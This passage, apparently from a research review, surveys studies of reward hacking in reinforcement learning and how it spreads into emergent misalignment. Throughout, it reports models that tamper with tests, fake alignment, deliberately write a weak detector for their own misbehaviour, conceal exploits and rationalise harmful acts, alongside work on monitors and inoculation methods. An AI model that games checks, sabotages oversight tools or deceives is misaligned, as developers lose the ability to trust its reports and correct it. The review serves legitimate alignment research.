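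At the point in training when the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in other ways. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers had it work on the code for their study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misbehaviour. This spread from a narrow habit to unrelated misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

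Safety training on chat-style prompts corrected the model's behaviour in chat, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps. Removing examples of hacking from the training data did not help. Preventing the hacks, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable, all helped. With inoculation, the model still learned to hack, but the other misconduct fell almost to its original level.

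Results from other models are less consistent. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models and programming problems that allowed three hacks (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). When the prompt described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. When the models learned about the hacks only from about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

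The wider misalignment varied widely between tests. In the worst of the runs that used only documents, the average over six tests was 12.8%, but nearly all of this came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. No other test in that run exceeded 5.5%.

A comment on the post *RL creates split personas* cites Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which Claude Opus 4.8 trained on a broad range of production hacks and became strongly reward-seeking but not emergently misaligned.

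Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Golechha and colleagues found that the invented documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised misalignment in two of their four models, an increase Anthropic had not seen. The documents may therefore cause part of the effect. OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models, which may have made them harder to shift. A stronger KL penalty was also associated with reasoning that did not mention the hack. The researchers suspect that such hacks are closer to memorised tricks and so would generalise less. A model may also misbehave only in settings that resemble its training, which general test questions would miss.

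### Giving permission to hack

Arithmetic shows why inoculation prompting might work. Suppose training always ends with the exploit at 99% of answers. If the exploit starts at 2%, the natural logarithm of the ratio of exploits to honest answers has to rise by 8.5. If a prompt that permits the exploit has already raised it to 90%, the log-ratio has to rise by only 2.4. Training then changes the weights less, so less of the change carries over when developers remove the prompt.

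On this account, the more strongly a prompt brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it should protect. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers can therefore test many prompts on the untrained model, which takes little compute, and use the strongest in the compute-intensive training run.

Finding a strong inoculation prompt can be hard. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the trait they named, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rephrasings of one prompt, and the most effective asked the model to play a villainous adviser. The post *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* found that simple prompts did not work against the deeper misalignment caused by training on realistic hacks. The only prompt that worked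 borrowed heavily from the one used to generate the training data.

Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation, with one training run for each of six prompts. Misalignment on two of their tests was highest under the inoculation prompts, the opposite of Anthropic's result. This is weak evidence that inoculation does harm, because each prompt had only one run and misalignment rates were low overall, but it suggests that the benefit may not carry over to every model.

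### Cues that bring the behaviour back

A model that behaves well without its training prompt may never have learned the unwanted behaviour in general, or it may have learned it only for that prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* points out that an ordinary evaluation cannot distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, evaluators can bring back parts of the training context.

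In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this for several supposed cures. Their models learned by imitating examples rather than from rewards. The misaligned examples included recipes with poisonous ingredients and code with hidden security flaws. Training on either can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, with and without a harmless cue from the training data.

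| Training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal recipes | A fishing trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Request to format the answer as code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Request to format the answer as code | Near 0% | 0.41% |
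| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Later training on helpful chats resulted in the smallest leak, but it also used the most benign data. In the second row, there were four times as many benign examples as insecure ones, and the benign examples suppressed misconduct only when the cue was absent.

Behaviour trained under inoculation prompts leaked too. One dataset mixed 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, with 3,000 ordinary examples. After training on it without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the dataset's special format. After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so in nine of ten runs, but restoring the prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite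 instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back at a substantial rate. With a different inoculation prompt, the behaviour leaked only when the test prompt closely resembled the training one, so how much leaks depends heavily on the wording.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar leak in models trained on insecure code. They had inoculated the models with training prompts that called them malicious and evil, but the misconduct returned under prompts that merely mentioned writing code, including one that described the code as secure.

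The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to whether it will bring back a suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activations under test prompts with those under the inoculation prompt. The more similar the activations were, the more of the behaviour returned, and this measure predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did. Developers could use it to look for dangerous prompts before release, but only among the prompts they think to try.

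Leakage may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and usually reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues found that, under the exact training prompt, about 12% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after it trained on its own deliberately false trivia answers, and about 22% after it trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also stopped harmless and opposite prompts from triggering misalignment. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including reasoning in the training examples also reduced leakage without eliminating it.

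Evidence also suggests that inoculation does more than tie a behaviour to a prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to at most 0.3% in three base models, and some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If inoculation only tied the behaviour to the prompt, restoring the prompt should have removed all of the protection.

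Developers could also try to directly remove misalignment that depends on the inoculation prompt. *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* describes further training that teaches the model to give the same answer with or without the prompt. Its measure of success is the re-elicitation gap, the difference in misalignment between the two conditions.

A small leak matters more the longer training lasts. Suppose honest solving makes up 99% of answers without the training prompt, and a tenth of every update made under that prompt also applies without it. With the reward gap of 0.4 from the two-behaviour example, the log-ratio of honest to exploit answers in deployment falls by 0.04 per unit of time. The exploit then takes 115 units to reach half the answers, ten times as long as under direct competition. The prompt delays the exploit, as an island with occasional migration would,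 but unlike a niche, it does not help honest solving recover once it becomes rare.

### Split personas

Reinforcement learning may separate behaviours by context even if nobody intends it. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, a language model simulates characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *RL creates split personas* argues that heavy reinforcement learning then breaks this character up, as the model learns to adopt whichever persona, values and beliefs are most likely to earn reward in each context.

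According to the post, training on a hackable task makes hacking more acceptable to the model everywhere, and further increases its acceptability in situations like that task. Suppose the log-ratio of exploits to honest answers is g in ordinary situations and g + c in hackable ones. Hackable tasks raise both g and c. Ordinary tasks lower g again but don't change c, so the model ends up honest in general but exploitative in situations that resemble a hackable task.

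This would be a form of coexistence, since each behaviour prevails where it earns more reward. But it would not preserve honest solving on the tasks where developers want it, because the exploit earns more there. The post concludes that alignment training, in any amount, may not be enough while developers also train on tasks that reward misconduct. It contains no new experiments, but the model that was aligned in chat and misaligned in agentic work fits the account well.

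The main alternative to the split-persona account is that the model has a single persona that tries to please whatever grader it believes it faces. *RL creates split personas* accepts that each explanation could be true of different kinds of misconduct. The split-persona account explains more naturally why a prompt about a fishing trip can trigger harmful advice, since no plausible grader would reward that advice. The single-persona account better explains why some models talk more about graders as training continues.

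If contexts do separate behaviours, developers could create a context for honesty. Inference-time inoculation moves the special cue from training prompts to deployment prompts. After reinforcement learning, developers would sample the model on a representative set of its training tasks and search the rollouts for exploits. They would rewrite those rollouts as honest solutions and fine-tune the model on the results, with the cue in every prompt. The exploit would have no reward advantage when the cue is present, because training with the cue would only involve imitating examples.

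The idea is largely untested. A difficult task in deployment would contain both the cue for honesty and many of the features that accompanied hacking in training, and it is hard to predict which would influence the model more. The rewritten examples would have to cover both common and unusual situations, and any exploit that reviewers missed would be presented to the model as approved behaviour. But the method would teach honest solutions to the contested tasks, which is an advantage over DPH-RL's rehearsal of easy problems.

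### Weights that developers can delete

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a method called GRAFT to confine exploits to weights they can delete, so that no prompt can reactivate them. They freeze the original network and add two small sets of new weights, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Both are active while the model attempts its training tasks. A monitor then marks rollouts in which it detects an exploit. Marked rollouts update only the forget adapter, at double strength, and all others update both adapters. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

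The monitor never changes a reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding an exploit. Marked rollouts also do not count towards the group average that GRPO uses to calculate advantages. In the earlier group of five successful exploits, three honest successes and two honest failures, ordinary GRPO gives the honest attempts a combined advantage of −2.5. If the monitor marks all five exploits, the average reward of the remaining rollouts is 0.6. Each honest success then gets +1 and each honest failure −1.5, so their combined advantage is zero.

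For the retain adapter, honest attempts therefore compete only with one another. This is closer to the definition of a niche than anything a prompt provides, although Ward and colleagues don't use the term. The protection weakens with each exploit the monitor misses. If it misses one of the five, the honest attempts' total falls to −0.83, a third of the original disadvantage.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and the arithmetic puzzle from *Countdown-Code*, in which a model can tamper with the test instead of finding the answer. The researchers first trained the model on that study's slightly contaminated examples. Their monitor detected only one kind of exploit, replacing the test with one that always passes. When they penalised detected exploits, the model stopped replacing the test but removed a rule from it in about 26% of rollouts, which the monitor could not detect.

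With GRAFT, the complete model used the detectable exploit in up to 38% of rollouts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, 1.6% of answers contained any exploit, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On a version of the puzzle that allowed no cheating, correct answers had risen from 60% to 79%. Deleting an adapter without first sorting the updates left exploits at about 22%, so most of the benefit came from the sorting.

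Surprisingly, undetected exploits also stayed rare. The known exploit may have acted as a decoy, since a model that already has a working exploit gains little by finding another. The researchers also suggest that the forget adapter may make undetected exploits more likely, which would shrink the retain adapter's updates as an inoculation prompt does. Their evidence does not settle which explanation is right, and the decoy explanation cannot account for some toy experiments in which undetected exploits remained common throughout training.

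Honest attempts can still disappear from the samples under GRAFT. Both adapters generate the rollouts, so a successful exploit in the forget adapter can crowd out honest solving. This happened in a list-sorting task where the model failed to distinguish prompts that allowed cheating from those that did not. It tried to cheat on all of them, which left the retain adapter with no honest solutions to learn from. A penalty for detected exploits did slightly better on this task because it made some honest attempts worthwhile.

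In the hard case, GRAFT therefore needs a separate supply of honest attempts. Ward and colleagues usually provide one by also training the retain adapter alone, either on tasks that allow no exploits or on the same tasks with a penalty. Omitting this extra training made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzle, but it reduced performance on the intended task almost to zero in two of six toy environments. When only half the puzzle prompts allowed cheating, ordinary inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT, which suggests that a supply of honest attempts can matter as much as the method of separation.

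Deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful skill. On programming tasks resembling the puzzle, deleting it returned the exploit rate to about its original level without reducing performance. On four of five less similar versions, performance fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. Unmarked rollouts train both adapters, so some of what the model learns from honest solutions ends up in the weights that developers discard.

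A larger experiment trained Qwen3-32B to imitate long coding sessions, half of which contained exploits. The researchers marked only a fifth of the sessions with exploits. When a prompt asked for exploits, the GRAFT model used none in 99 test tasks, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data used them in about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods had similarly low exploit rates. Each result comes from a single training run. The GRAFT result shows how strongly deletion can suppress a behaviour, though a model that ignores a legitimate request to look for exploits may be less useful to security testers.

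Inoculation adapters combine the two kinds of separation. Developers first train a small set of added weights to produce the unwanted trait, keep these weights active while the rest of the model learns, and then remove them. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports stronger suppression than with prompts, even for traits that prompts can barely elicit. GRAFT did better in the 32-billion-parameter experiment, perhaps because its forget adapter kept changing along with the rest of the model.

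Developers can also put the honest behaviour in separate weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds an honest persona that is switched off while the main model answers, then switched on to review what it did. In one test, the main model was a version of Llama-3.3-70B that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal that it did so. The main model never admitted this when asked to review itself. *Split Personality Training* reports that the honest persona detected the exploits with up to 96% accuracy, though it seemed to rely about equally on the main model's hidden knowledge and on surface clues. The persona cannot affect the main model's answer, so this method preserves honest reporting but not honest solving. The persona's reports could still help direct audits.

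### Motives and rewards

Developers might be able to preserve an aligned motive even when they cannot preserve aligned actions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that rewards determine actions more than they determine motives, which it defines as high-level features of the network that influence behaviour across many situations. As in the behavioral selection model, different motives can lead to the same rewarded actions, so an aligned motive would earn no less reward than the others, though it could still be lost to random drift.

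Interventions on motives would also meet less resistance, because they don't require the model to give up reward. If a model exploits a broken test while believing that its developers allow it, reinforcement might strengthen the exploit without strengthening an intention to deceive them. This is one interpretation of inoculation prompting. The post also cites evidence that training on correct solutions can increase hacking if the reasoning in them considers exploits, which suggests that training reinforces more than the final action.

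When two behaviours earn equal reward, the plain gradient tends to favour the more common one, so the outcome is not purely random. If the same holds for motives, an aligned motive that dominates before reinforcement learning would have an advantage, so developers would benefit from strengthening it beforehand.

But the rewards may not be equal. Suppose a model with an aligned motive uses the exploit on 80% of tasks and solves the rest honestly, while a reward-seeking model always uses the exploit. Their average rewards are 0.92 and 1.0. If the two motives start out equally common, this gap of 0.08 would reduce the aligned motive to 1.8% after 50 units of time, whereas honest solving itself would fall to that level after ten. Only an aligned motive that never lowers the model's reward would avoid the gap completely.

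A reward-seeking model reasons about how to earn reward, so it might also find exploits that other models miss. According to the same comment that described the Opus 4.8 result, reasoning about graders appeared to bring higher reward by the end of training. If so, the reward-seeking motive itself has a reward advantage on tasks where knowing the grader helps.

A model could also keep its stated motive but change its beliefs. *RL creates split personas* quotes Anthropic's account of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections. A model that reaches such conclusions whenever they are convenient can exploit as often as a reward-seeker while still expressing good intentions.

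The argument therefore holds only for motives that produce the same actions with equal efficiency. Inoculation is the closest to a test of it. Models that hacked during training behaved differently afterwards depending on how the prompt described the hacking, but the prompts also changed the context to which the hacking was tied. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the evidence as suggestive and notes that actions may matter more than motives.

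### A supply of honest behaviour from other tasks

A population can persist in a habitat where it would otherwise die out if enough migrants keep arriving. Similarly, training on tasks where good behaviour earns the most reward might replenish honest behaviour on contested tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, provides some of the best evidence for this idea, although it was not designed to test it.

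In one experiment, researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. Rewards depended on how well the model showed the trait. The model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than a model trained with the same amount of computation on the usual data alone. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

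A narrower version of the experiment is more directly relevant to replenishment. When all of the added conversations were about health, the score on a test of reward hacking in impossible programming tasks still rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher is better). Honest conduct therefore carried over from health to programming, where the added data had never rewarded it.

The rewards mattered more than the conversations. Training on the same broader set of conversations but rewarding only general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations. The trained model also refused more often, with refusals rising from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% on alignment tests. Refusals don't explain the whole effect, though, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations among questions that neither model refused.

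How much such training could offset the exploit depends on how well each behaviour transfers between tasks. Suppose 5% of training favours honesty by a reward gap of 0.4, and hackable tasks favour the exploit by the same gap. If the other 95% is all hackable, an update from the honest tasks must affect behaviour on the hackable tasks 19 times as strongly as an update from the hackable tasks themselves. If only a tenth of that 95% is hackable, the effect must be about twice as strong. Developers would therefore get more from the same 5% by first repairing as many faulty tests as possible.

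Jagadeesh and colleagues measured hacking in separate tests and did not vary how many of the usual training tasks rewarded an exploit. Their results show that honest behaviour learned outside those tasks can spread, but not that it can persist on tasks that keep rewarding the exploit.

The trained behaviour also resisted later attempts to undo it. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had skipped this stage of reinforcement learning. But the second model had also skipped the ordinary reinforcement learning, so the benefit may have come from the amount of training rather than the beneficial traits.

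### Shelter for unwanted behaviour

Separation protects unwanted behaviours just as well as wanted ones. The fish recipes made misconduct hard to find by limiting it to particular subjects, and chat-style safety training left Anthropic's hacking model misaligned in agentic work. Some harmful behaviours that researchers planted in models also survived safety training. A niche that lets honest solving recover after becoming rare could likewise let an exploit recover after developers had almost removed it.

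Methods for making a persona resistant to change have the same drawback. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that these methods could lock in an undesirable persona. If a model has already learned an exploit that nobody has noticed, stabilising its character could make the exploit harder to train away.

Deleting weights avoids part of this problem because it removes one behaviour instead of protecting both. But which behaviour it removes depends on the monitor's labels. If the monitor marked honest solutions as exploits, GRAFT would confine honest skill to the forget adapter and delete it. If the labels were exchanged as Moya and colleagues describe, the same weights and rewards could require the opposite deletion, so the method still depends on information from outside the reward.

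The monitor can miss some exploits, as the puzzle experiment showed, but its labels must still separate honest from dishonest work overall. A keyword that usually indicates tampering might also appear in an honest repair of a broken test. If the monitor marked every rollout containing that keyword, training would gradually move this rare and valuable behaviour into the part of the model that developers intend to delete.
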